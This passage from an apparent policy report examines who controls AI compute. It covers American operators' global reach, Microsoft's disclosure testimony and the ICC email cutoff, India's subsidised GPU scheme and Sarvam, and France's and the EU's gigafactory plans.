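| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unidentified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one project in five but nearly half of the total by value, because their projects were much larger than average. They were even more prominent in AI projects. Including those that supplied hardware or money or owned the site, American companies had a role in 93% of AI projects by value, compared with 0.3% for Chinese companies. Every AI project with published information about its GPUs used American designs.

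The only identified operators, by value, were American in 26 countries and Chinese in eight, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only five countries had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Few governments had therefore spread their risk between the United States and China.

The largest weakness in the data is that 36% of the value has no identified operator. If these projects resemble the rest, the American share is closer to 75% than to 48%. The paper's figure of about 53% for the value operated by foreign companies also counts Chinese companies operating in China as foreign. Without them, the figure is about 49%.

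Investment value is also a loose measure of compute. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, told the French inquiry that its 2017 plan for France was worth €6 billion over fifteen years, much of it for construction, grid connections and running costs. A plan like that buys far fewer AI chips per dollar than spending on a cluster does. The Chinese figures are probably too low, since little information about data centres in China is public.

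### The American share of the world total

Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over, either because it is on American soil or because an American company operates it:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

The United States has 54% of the world's hyperscale data centre capacity, according to the market research firm Synergy, and all of it is under American territorial jurisdiction. American companies also operate 48% of data centre investment outside the United States, measured by value. If they operate the same share of the 46% of capacity in other countries, American law can reach a further 22% or so of the world total through the operator's nationality, which brings the total to about 76%. Using the 56% figure for AI projects instead of the 48% raises the total to about 80%.

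Synergy's figure covers hyperscale data centres of all kinds, many of which do little AI work. Epoch AI's shares for AI compute (72% in the United States, about 10% in China and 18% elsewhere) fit the question better. If American companies operate 56% of the 18%, the sum becomes:

72% + 0.56 × 18% = about 82%

China's 10% stays out of the multiplication because American companies operate very little AI compute there.

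This is only an illustration, because the two sources measure different things. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of chips delivered up to 2026, while Richardson and colleagues added up the dollar value of projects they had found by 2024, some of them only planned. The uncertainty about operators makes little difference to the total, because most of the American reach comes from chips in the United States. The total would be 72% if American companies operated none of the 18%, and about 87% if they also operated every AI project with an unidentified operator. The 56% is more useful to a government building its own clusters, because it concerns compute outside the United States.

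Richardson and colleagues describe operators as possibly the second most far-reaching tool the United States has for influencing AI development abroad, after chip export controls. The United States can use this tool even after chips have been delivered. They saw few such tools for data centres without American operators, including many in India and South Korea. The American rule of November 2026 on renting out computing power has since narrowed this gap by covering operators of any nationality that use controlled chips.

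### Microsoft's testimony in France

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). A senator asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit approval. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that he could not. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

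The Assemblée nationale inquiry returned to the question in May 2026, with Google and AWS also present. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether the companies were legally required to hand over data once a judge had upheld a demand for it. De Bilbao answered that Microsoft contests such demands in court and had never disclosed data belonging to a European public administration. She said there had been one case in three years for private companies. AWS called the question hypothetical because it had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google's representative said the company cooperates with judges, whether American or French.

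Disclosure of European government data under these laws seems to be very rare, but the companies would still have to comply with a final order if they were technically able to. A ministry storing routine correspondence might accept that risk, but a defence ministry probably should not, because the American government would be most likely to insist on disclosure when the data mattered most.

### The prosecutor's email account

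In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. According to court staff cited in the Associated Press report *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025), Microsoft cancelled Khan's email address and he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Banks in the United Kingdom also blocked his accounts.

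Microsoft disputes part of this. In a statement to Danish media on 28 May, Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in contact with the ICC since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services, and that it had not stopped or suspended its services to the court at any point. Brad Smith, the company's president, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In these statements, neither Microsoft nor Smith denied that Khan had lost his account.

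It is less clear who decided to end Khan's service. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the ICC had made the decision, "not Microsoft", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). A customer's administrators can indeed disable individual accounts. But Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct the testimony and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to a Register report summarised in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. That makes it hard to argue that the court alone made the decision.

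An official at the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands lost his email because of an American order, even though the United States has not joined the court. It is unclear which party disabled the account. The United States later sanctioned several of the court's judges too, including Nicolas Guillou of France. Google's representative confirmed to the Assemblée nationale that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even for private use.

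An operator can also withdraw services from a national government under its own policies, without an order from any government. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry. It had found evidence supporting parts of a report in The Guardian about the ministry's use of its cloud, including storage in the Netherlands.

De Bilbao told the French inquiry that it would be "suicidal" for Microsoft to shut down its European services, given how much it invests there. This is a good reason to doubt that Microsoft would cut off a whole country. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that Microsoft would cut off a single court, company or research institute, which it could lose as a customer at little cost.

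### Local operators, customer keys and disconnected sites

Cloud companies now sell several arrangements meant to deal with these risks.

A local company can operate the cloud with licensed American software. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Google has an observer's seat without a vote or veto. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology. Microsoft says that it has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically separate from Microsoft's public cloud. S3NS received SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's strictest cloud certification, in December 2025, after five years of work. Bleu was still waiting for it in May 2026.

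Under such an arrangement, an American order to Google or Microsoft does not give the authorities access to the customer's data, and neither company can lock the customer's account. Some legal risk remains because American courts can also claim jurisdiction over European companies that do enough business in the United States. The local operator still has to import its AI chips, as other operators do, and depends on its American supplier for new software. SecNumCloud requires a plan for losing access to the supplier's technology, but Google's representative acknowledged that any migration would be very complex.

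The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, launched in January 2026, looks similar but has a different owner. Its staff and management are in Europe, it has its own copy of the source code, and AWS says it could keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. AWS also promises customers twelve months' notice before it ends a service. But Amazon owns it, so American authorities can address orders to the parent company, and the promised notice does not exempt Amazon from sanctions law.

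Customers can limit what a foreign operator can disclose by encrypting their data and keeping the key on their own equipment or with another company. An operator that receives a CLOUD Act order can then hand over only unreadable files. This works well for stored data, but an AI model has to process readable data, so the chip must decrypt it first. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by isolating the data inside the processor, where the operator's staff can't read it, but the customer then has to trust the processor's designer, which is usually American too. Holding the key also doesn't keep a service running. If the operator closes the account, the customer may lose access to its files.

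The best protection against a sudden cut-off is a disconnected installation. Microsoft and Google both sell versions of their cloud software, including AI services, that run in a customer's own data centre without any link to the company. With Microsoft's version, Azure Local, the customer also owns the hardware. No one in the United States can lock the system remotely or copy data from it. However, the customer can't rent more capacity when it needs it, which is the main convenience of a cloud, and has to bring in new models and security updates by hand. Milward made a more limited claim to the British MPs, saying that Azure Local can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload".

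A locally owned data centre can still depend on foreign software. According to Cyrielle Chatelain's summary of the French inquiry's report, the state's supporting software depends on three American suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and VMware.

A government could reasonably combine several of these arrangements, using an ordinary American cloud for public websites, a local operator for health records, and a disconnected cluster for defence. But none of them provides a large, cheap, up-to-date AI cluster that no American decision could affect.

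### What the host government can do

The host government has powers of its own, since the buildings and chips are on its territory.

The host state can demand information from a foreign operator. French authorities send Google about 15,000 requests a year, including judicial and administrative orders, and Google told the Assemblée nationale that it answers 80% of them. Inspectors can also enter a data centre, but they cannot tell by looking at the servers whether the machines are training a weapon-design model or recommending films. To learn what a cluster is doing, they need the operator's records and cooperation.

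The host country can also penalise companies for obeying a foreign order. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement. A company that transfers the data unlawfully risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. This gives Microsoft and Google a strong reason to fight American orders, but a company that loses in court may have to break either American or EU law.

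Taxes and permits give governments more everyday leverage. A government can tax a data centre's property, electricity or revenue, and it can refuse the grid connection that an expansion needs. Milward reassured the British MPs that Microsoft's infrastructure "is not on wheels", which also means the company can't move it when taxes rise. But Microsoft can still build its next data centre in another country. Because AI chips become outdated within a few years, a government that taxed existing sites too heavily would soon be taxing old equipment.

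Seizure is the most drastic option and, for large AI clusters, essentially untested. Soldiers could take a data centre's building, power supply and chips within hours, but they would not have the passwords, the encryption keys or the software that divides work among thousands of machines, much of which the operator may manage from abroad. Local engineers could erase standard Nvidia servers and install open-source software and an open-weight model, which might take weeks or months. Chips that Google or Amazon designed for their own clouds would be much harder to use without those companies' help.

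A government that seized a foreign-operated cluster would have to expect the United States to stop further chip deliveries and other foreign operators to cancel their projects. Seizure would make sense mainly for a government that had already lost access to the cluster's services, or was sure it soon would. The threat of seizure may be more useful than seizure itself, because an American operator with billions of dollars of equipment in a country has a good reason to lobby Washington against cutting that country off.

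## India: public money for privately owned chips

India's main national compute programme, the IndiaAI Mission, pays part of the bill when Indian researchers, start-ups and public bodies rent AI chips from private cloud companies. It owns almost no chips itself. The cabinet approved the programme in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.1 billion at 95 rupees to the dollar) over five years. Compute gets over 40% of the money, and the rest goes to areas such as datasets, AI models, start-up finance and training for students.

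### From application to use

Cloud companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid sets the price, and other companies can join the scheme by matching it. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that new companies can apply every quarter at the same price or a lower one. Fifteen companies had joined by August 2026, including Jio Platforms (part of Reliance), Tata Communications and Yotta.

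The scheme did not add many chips to India at first. *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs* (Agrawal, 2025) reported that over 10,000 of the first 14,000 GPUs were already in the companies' data centres or with partners of Amazon's cloud division.

Suppose a start-up in Pune wants 64 H100s for a month to adapt an open-weight model to Marathi. It applies through the IndiaAI Compute Portal, a website open to start-ups, small businesses, universities, students and government agencies. If IndiaAI approves the project, the start-up uses one provider's machines over the internet, as any cloud customer would. At the 2025 tender price of 134.10 rupees per GPU per hour for a monthly booking, this costs about 6.2 million rupees ($65,000). The state covers up to 40%, so the start-up pays at least $39,000.

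Developers of foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, apply separately. IndiaAI had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025, and by August 2026 it had selected 20 of them. The developers keep the intellectual property. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the state covers all of their compute costs instead of 40%.

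### What an hour costs

Ministers usually quote a price of about 65 rupees (68 cents) an hour, which is probably an average of what users pay across all chip types, including weak ones. The average winning bid was about 115 rupees, and a 40% subsidy brings that down to 69. The independent tracker veda.ng objects that the quoted price is close to the tender price of entry-level chips, and that chips suitable for training cost much more. The table applies the 40% subsidy to on-demand tender prices that veda.ng and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) give for particular chips.

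| Chip | Tender price per hour | User's price after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 57 rupees | 34 rupees ($0.36) |
| Nvidia H100 | 153 rupees | 92 rupees ($0.97) |
| AMD MI300X | 168 rupees | 101 rupees ($1.06) |
| Nvidia B200 | 323 rupees | 194 rupees ($2.04) |

Under a dollar an hour is very cheap for an H100. One official told Business Standard that even the unsubsidised tender prices were much lower than GPU prices anywhere else.

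### 38,231 chips, of which about 7,400 were in use

In March 2026 the government told parliament that the mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, according to Lokmat Times (2026). A GPU counts as onboarded once a provider has agreed to supply it under the scheme, whether or not the provider has installed it or anyone is using it. In June 2025, providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the mission had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

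The best figures on use come from an IndiaAI letter to its providers, reported by The Economic Times and cited here from veda.ng. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were using 7,418, or 22% of the GPUs committed. The ministry has not published these figures, but they fit with other evidence. Rajan Anandan of the venture capital firm Peak XV said in an interview, CINA Radio's *Affordablity Is Key To AI Success In India* (2026), that India had fewer than 10,000 active GPUs at the end of 2025 and that the number had since grown tenfold. If he is right, much of the growth must have happened outside the public scheme, because the scheme's whole pool is smaller than the increase.

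The hours IndiaAI has granted look small too. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, puts the total at 9.3 million GPU hours across 237 projects. The full pool could supply that in ten days. The total probably excludes the foundation models, since the reported grant for Sarvam's model alone comes to about 18 million hours.

Spending has been correspondingly slow. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) shows that the mission spent 19 crore rupees in its first financial year and 257 crore in the first nine months of its second. By 9 February 2026, after almost two years, IndiaAI had received 401 crore ($42 million), or 3.9% of the five-year budget. The ministry asked for 2,000 crore for 2026–27 and got 1,000 crore.

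The ministry told the committee that the early work went into setting up institutions and rules. Low use also held down spending, because the state pays nothing for an idle chip. If users rented 7,418 GPUs all year at 115 rupees an hour each, the state's 40% share of the rent would come to only about 300 crore rupees.

### Five years of chip time, paid in advance

Providers bear most of the cost when chips are idle. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026. In response, the government will let providers sell their capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, though they will still need an American licence for large rentals to Chinese companies. The state will also buy five years of chip time from the winners of the latest bidding round, which is for 10,000 new GPUs, and pass it on to users as they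 apply.

The second change is big because 10,000 GPUs at the earlier average price of 115 rupees cost about 1,000 crore a year, the mission's entire budget for 2026–27, before counting any payments from users. The state also takes over the risk that nobody will want the chips in the fourth and fifth years, when much better ones will be available. Providers get a guaranteed income that they can show to investors.

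India appears to be planning a larger second phase. The Hindi-language newspaper Jagran describes a central government fund of 20,000 crore rupees for frontier AI and compute, nearly twice the original mission's budget, and a campaign to get Punjab a fair share of it. A trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, puts the pool at 62,000 GPUs and the goal at 200,000. Because many of the first 38,000 sat idle, a higher count would mean little unless the ministry also published usage figures.

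### Sarvam

The mission's best-known beneficiary is Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. The government chose it on 26 April 2025 to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for public services, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). According to press reports cited by veda.ng, Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months, over a tenth of the whole pool, at a cost of 247 crore rupees ($26 million). These figures are plausible because they imply a price of about 138 rupees per GPU hour, close to the tender price.

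It is less clear who paid. The same reports put the subsidy at ₹99 crore ($10 million), exactly 40% of the bill, although foundation models were supposed to get 100%. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* adds that the state will get convertible instruments, which can turn into shares, in connection with a funding round that values Sarvam at $1.5 billion. A 1–2% stake would be worth $15–30 million, which is more than the subsidy and about the size of the full bill, so the state may be covering everything, partly as a subsidy and partly as an investment. The contracts are not public.

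Sarvam released two models in early 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and published their weights. By the company's own tests, the larger one is about as good as gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of similar size that OpenAI had released about seven months earlier, and is better in Indian languages. Companies choose which tests they publish, so this is only moderate evidence. Still, the start-up did well to get within a year of OpenAI's open-weight release by training its own model from scratch with $26 million of compute. The best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies and are several times larger, were already much better.

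In August 2026 Sarvam planned to release its next model, with a trillion parameters, within six months, according to 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that has invested in Sarvam, expects the model to be globally competitive. It would still be smaller than the top models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to the report. Size alone is a poor guide to quality, but a larger model usually needs more compute to train well.

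### What the public pool can train

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. Over six months, Sarvam's 4,096 chips could therefore do:

4,096 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds = about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is roughly what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Sarvam also needed chip time for experiments and failed runs, so only part of the total went into its final models.

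Colossus 2, the SpaceX site, has 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so that power could run some 700,000 H100s, which would do Sarvam's six months of work in about a day. The site's actual chips are newer and do more computation per watt, so it would be faster still.

Nobody can combine the 38,231 chips in the Indian pool, because they belong to fifteen companies, are of many makes, and sit in separate data centres without the fast links that training needs. Combining them all would narrow the gap to a factor of about 20. A developer of large models therefore depends on the biggest single cluster that a provider can set aside for months.

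The government also wants some chips of its own. The mission's targets include a "sovereign" cluster of 3,000 GPUs, and the state has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) for a government data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the Delhi system is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s. A system of that size is useful for ministries that want to run models on confidential records, but too small to train large models.

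### The private campuses

Companies are planning sites much larger than the public pool. In October 2025 Google announced that it would invest $15 billion over five years in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, including in a data centre campus of about a gigawatt. Google will operate the campus for its own services and its cloud customers, with the Adani group and the telecoms company Airtel as partners. If the entire public pool consisted of H100s, it would draw about 50 megawatts, a twentieth of the campus's capacity.

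Reliance, India's largest private company, is building data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat, next to its oil refinery. In February 2026 its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said the site would grow to several gigawatts, with the first 120 megawatts due in the second half of the year. He said it would run on Reliance's own solar power. Reliance has a large domestic market through its phone network, Jio, which has around 500 million customers. The project is not wholly Indian, however, as Google is also a partner at Jamnagar, with a cloud region there.

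Yotta, an Indian operator that already supplies the public scheme, plans to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. That would be two and a half times the size of the public pool and cost about seven times the mission's whole budget. Tata's data centre business has signed OpenAI as its first customer, for 100 megawatts that could grow to a gigawatt. Microsoft and Amazon have promised tens of billions of dollars more. These are all plans, and companies can announce power capacity years before they connect it.

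Besides granting permits, the government gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday in its 2026 budget. The holiday runs until 2047 and covers services they provide to customers worldwide from Indian data centres. It subsidises placing chips in India, regardless of who owns or uses them. A campus in Visakhapatnam could mostly serve users in Jakarta or London.

### Access or independence

The government's stated aim in spreading chips among many users is to "democratize" access to compute. The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also talks of making India the world's capital of AI applications, especially in farming, health care and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. A frontier-sized cluster would serve one developer, who might fail, while the same money can support hundreds of smaller projects. Of the 190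 projects the mission had approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small businesses, and 27 to universities. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, also describes India as preferring to put AI to everyday use rather than compete at the frontier.

This is a reasonable strategy for a country with 22 official languages and customers who will pay less than $5 a month for a chatbot. Most such applications need inference and small training runs, which scattered chips can handle. The low use is awkward for the government, because if small users were short of chips, they should have rented more than a fifth of what was on offer at these prices. They may instead lack data, engineers or customers, or find the application process too slow.

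Nishant Sahdev argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that a government should not subsidise something that would happen anyway. Compute gets cheaper every year without India's help, and the chips are nearly worthless after about eight years. Good data in India's many languages lasts, but it will not appear unless someone pays for it.

Sahdev is right that chips age quickly, though under the original scheme the providers bore that loss. The argument is weaker on supply, because falling prices help a country only as long as foreign companies are willing and allowed to sell to it. The consultancy Primus Partners warns in India Education Diary's *AI Sovereignty needs R&D focus* (2026) that dependence on foreign models and infrastructure could become a strategic weakness. The parliamentary committee has also expressed concern about the development of a sovereign model,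 and about hardware costs, supply delays, power, water and the tax holiday.

The IndiaAI Mission does little about this dependence. It makes American-designed chips cheaper for Indians to rent, and more rentals lead to more orders for Nvidia. The ministry itself said in March 2026 that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. The mission does give India experience that no foreign government can take back. Sarvam's engineers now know how to train a model with 105 billion parameters.

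### Indian chips

India is spending far more on chipmaking than on AI compute. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second semiconductor programme worth 1.27 lakh crore rupees, about $13.4 billion, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). The programme covers up to half of chip design companies' early costs and 30% of investments by firms that make chipmaking equipment. Three of the 12 manufacturing projects approved so far have begun commercial production.

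India's planned chip factories will not supply AI chips soon. The largest, Tata's at Dholera, will use processes of 28 nanometres and older, which suit cars and household appliances. Nvidia's current chips need processes several generations newer. Vaishnaw hopes India will be self-sufficient in chips in about six years. In November 2026 the government was still finalising its roadmap for an Indian GPU. TSMC in Taiwan would probably have to manufacture it, so American export rules would still apply.

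### The three questions for India

Most of India's public compute pool could keep running for a few years without a foreign supplier, because Indian companies own and operate most of the chips and Sarvam's weights are in India. The operators would slowly run out of spare parts and fall behind on software. Google's campus could be cut off suddenly, because its operator answers to American law. As American-run sites grow, a rising share of the compute in India will be exposed to such a cut-off, even though the amount under Indian control will also rise.

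India controls nothing that the United States or China would find as hard to replace as a chipmaking machine. Its strongest sources of leverage are its huge number of AI users and its engineers, including a large part of the world's chip designers, many of whom work in the Indian offices of American companies. The government could tax or restrict those offices, but that would immediately hurt India's own economy. The gigawatt campuses may add some leverage later, once American companies have spent billions of dollars on buildings they can't move. For now, India is in a poor position to make threats because it is competing to attract that investment.

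India has trained a respectable model, at about the level of an American open-weight model from the previous year. Training a frontier model would take a cluster perhaps a hundred times the size of Sarvam's. Yotta's planned 95,000 GPUs would be a serious start if a single developer could use most of them for several months. At the tender price for a B200, renting 95,000 chips for six months would cost over $1.4 billion, more than the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget.

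## France and the European Union: private campuses and public gigafactories

India's government pays part of the rent on chips that private companies already own. France's government pays for very little directly and instead offers land and electricity to investors, who have promised far more money than the IndiaAI Mission will spend. Through its own programme, the European Union wants to commit to buying computing time from seven large sites, which it calls AI gigafactories, so that private investors will pay to build them. In early December 2026 the EU had not chosen any of the sites.

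### Electricity, land and €109 billion

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, most of it private money for data centres. France could offer investors surplus electricity, thanks in part to its nuclear plants, and 35 sites where the government had already looked into land, grid connections and permits. In 2024 the country exported 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported, an average of about 10 gigawatts, which is enough for roughly ten sites like Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

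France's list of sites may be worth more to investors than its cheap nuclear power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that opening a year late would cost its owner about $540 million over the site's life, while paying double for electricity would cost $441 million. An extra year's wait for a French permit could therefore wipe out an investor's savings on electricity.

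The €109 billion is a sum of promises with different dates and conditions. The United Arab Emirates promised €30–50 billion and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield €20 billion, so these two foreign sources may account for almost two-thirds of the total.

Little of this €109 billion can have turned into running chips yet. The largest French project costs €50 billion for 1.4 gigawatts, and at that rate the full sum would pay for about 3 gigawatts. *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031's scenario about the continent's future with AI, puts all of Europe at around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, with most of it in the Nordic countries, so France must have less than 1 gigawatt.

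It probably has much less. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report from July, described a data centre near Paris owned by the French AI company Mistral as one of the largest in the EU, but the site's chips seem to need only about 30 megawatts. Other projects were still obtaining permits. In July 2026, the Marseille start-up Sesterce announced that it had a building permit for an AI data centre at Alixan, in south-eastern France (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*).

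Europe 2031 predicts that this will change quickly. In its default forecast, France has nearly 8 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031, or 37% of Europe's total. The forecast assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced.

### The campus at Fouju

*France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, a June 2026 AFP report in Terra Daily, describes the €50 billion "AI Campus" planned in Fouju, a village of 650 people between Paris and Fontainebleau. The funders are Mistral, Nvidia, the French state's investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that also backs AI projects in the Gulf. When they announced the project in May 2025, they planned to start building in the second half of 2026, open in 2028 and eventually reach 1.4 gigawatts.

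Nvidia's role is unusual because it would be both an investor and, presumably, the chip supplier. Computing equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so well over €25 billion of the €50 billion would go to hardware. Nvidia could invest a few billion and receive several times that amount in orders.

The campus would be in France, use chips from an American supplier, and have owners from at least three countries. Bpifrance's stake gives the French state a say it would not have in an Amazon data centre. But it matters more who will operate the machines and who will rent them. According to the project's website, the campus will provide infrastructure for companies that specialise in new technologies and develop AI, which could equally mean Mistral or an American developer.

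In June 2026 the planners were still explaining the project to residents. Some residents were worried about an opinion from the regional environment authority that called the project's scale "extraordinary". If the campus opens in 2028, it will be two years behind Colossus 2, and it will reach its full 1.4 gigawatts later. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect that France's gigawatt-scale projects will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

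### Mistral's own chips

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, makes the chatbot Le Chat and publishes the weights of many of its models. It used to rent its chips, as most developers do, but is now buying its own.

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). The loan is about three-quarters of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. It comes to about $60,000 per GPU, presumably including a share of the servers and cables. That price fits Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A Blackwell GPU counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so the site would have about 35,000 H100-equivalents.

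If Mistral used the site only for training, it could do more than eight times as much training in six months as the Indian start-up Sarvam could with its public allocation. Colossus 2 has at least twenty times the capacity of Mistral's site. McNeil judges that Mistral has not kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek, and a compute gap of this size is surely part of the reason.

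In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) presents the round as a shift in Mistral's business from making models to owning infrastructure. Mistral's first big infrastructure customer is an American company, Microsoft. In July, Microsoft agreed to use part of the GPU capacity that Mistral is building in Europe, in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

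The deal helps Mistral borrow, because lenders value a customer with Microsoft's credit. It also reverses the usual relationship, since a French operator could now in principle refuse service to an American company. But the chips that Microsoft rents are not training French models. If Microsoft left when the contract ended, Mistral would still owe money for many ageing GPUs.

Foreign investors own a good part of Mistral. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% in September 2025, and earlier investors include Nvidia and the American venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed. These minority shareholders can't lock a customer's account or hand over data, but a takeover by an American company would bring Mistral's data centres under the same American laws that make French officials worry about Microsoft. The French government can block such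 a sale under its foreign investment rules.

### What a gigafactory must contain

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) runs the EU's joint supercomputers and is also in charge of the gigafactories. Its nineteen existing "AI factories" are support centres for researchers and small companies, built around public supercomputers. The most powerful is built around JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times that capacity and to be able to train, adapt and run very large models.

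The EU wants four medium sites and three large ones, each built in two phases.

| Requirement or payment, per site | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum AI compute at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum AI compute after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
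| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, second phase, not yet budgeted | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Capacity in the gigafactory tender is measured in H100-equivalents, so about 40,000 Blackwell GPUs would be enough for a large site and 30,000 for a medium one. Press reports, including McNeil's, usually give a much higher figure of at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips per gigafactory.

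At 2 kilowatts per Blackwell GPU, a medium site with the required 120 megawatts could run 60,000 GPUs, twice the minimum number. Bidders may propose less power if they can justify it. Even after expansion, the seven sites together would need only 930 megawatts for computing, slightly less than Colossus 2 alone already has.

### Who pays

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced €30 billion for AI gigafactories, of which €10 billion would be public and €20 billion private, as McNeil reported. Most of the public money is not yet secured. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. Member states have to match it, bringing the total to €2 billion. Another €4 billion from the EU, also to be matched by member states, depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which they have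 yet to agree.

The EU and the member states will support the gigafactories by buying computing time for five years rather than by giving construction grants. They will start paying only when the chips are running, so the builders have to raise all the money beforehand. EuroHPC JU puts the cost at €4–5 billion or more per site.

A medium site that opens at the minimum size needs about 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, which would cost around €520 million at the price Mistral paid. The EU may pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, in this case €89 million, so the site would not qualify for the full €100 million.

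A somewhat larger site would get €100 million from the EU and €100 million from its own government, or €40 million a year in total. At an assumed price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, that would buy 20 million hours a year, the output of about 2,300 H100s running continuously. This is 9% of the minimum size, so the builders would have to find other customers for nearly all the remaining capacity.

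The public buyers also don't plan to use their hours mainly for frontier training. Ready-to-use AI services, such as models that a local authority can use without its own engineers, will take up half of their time at the medium sites and 40% at the large ones. The rest will go to chips and tools for developers. If a public body wants a whole cluster for one big training run, the operator only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis".

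### Who may build and use them

A consortium can include companies from many friendly countries, but its coordinator must be under European control. The control rules apply to every layer of ownership, so an American company can't qualify by setting up a subsidiary in Dublin. The operator must be established in the EU, and qualified staff of the operator or coordinator must do critical work, such as system administration, inside the EU. These rules are a sensible response to the problem that Microsoft France's representative admitted to the French Senate.

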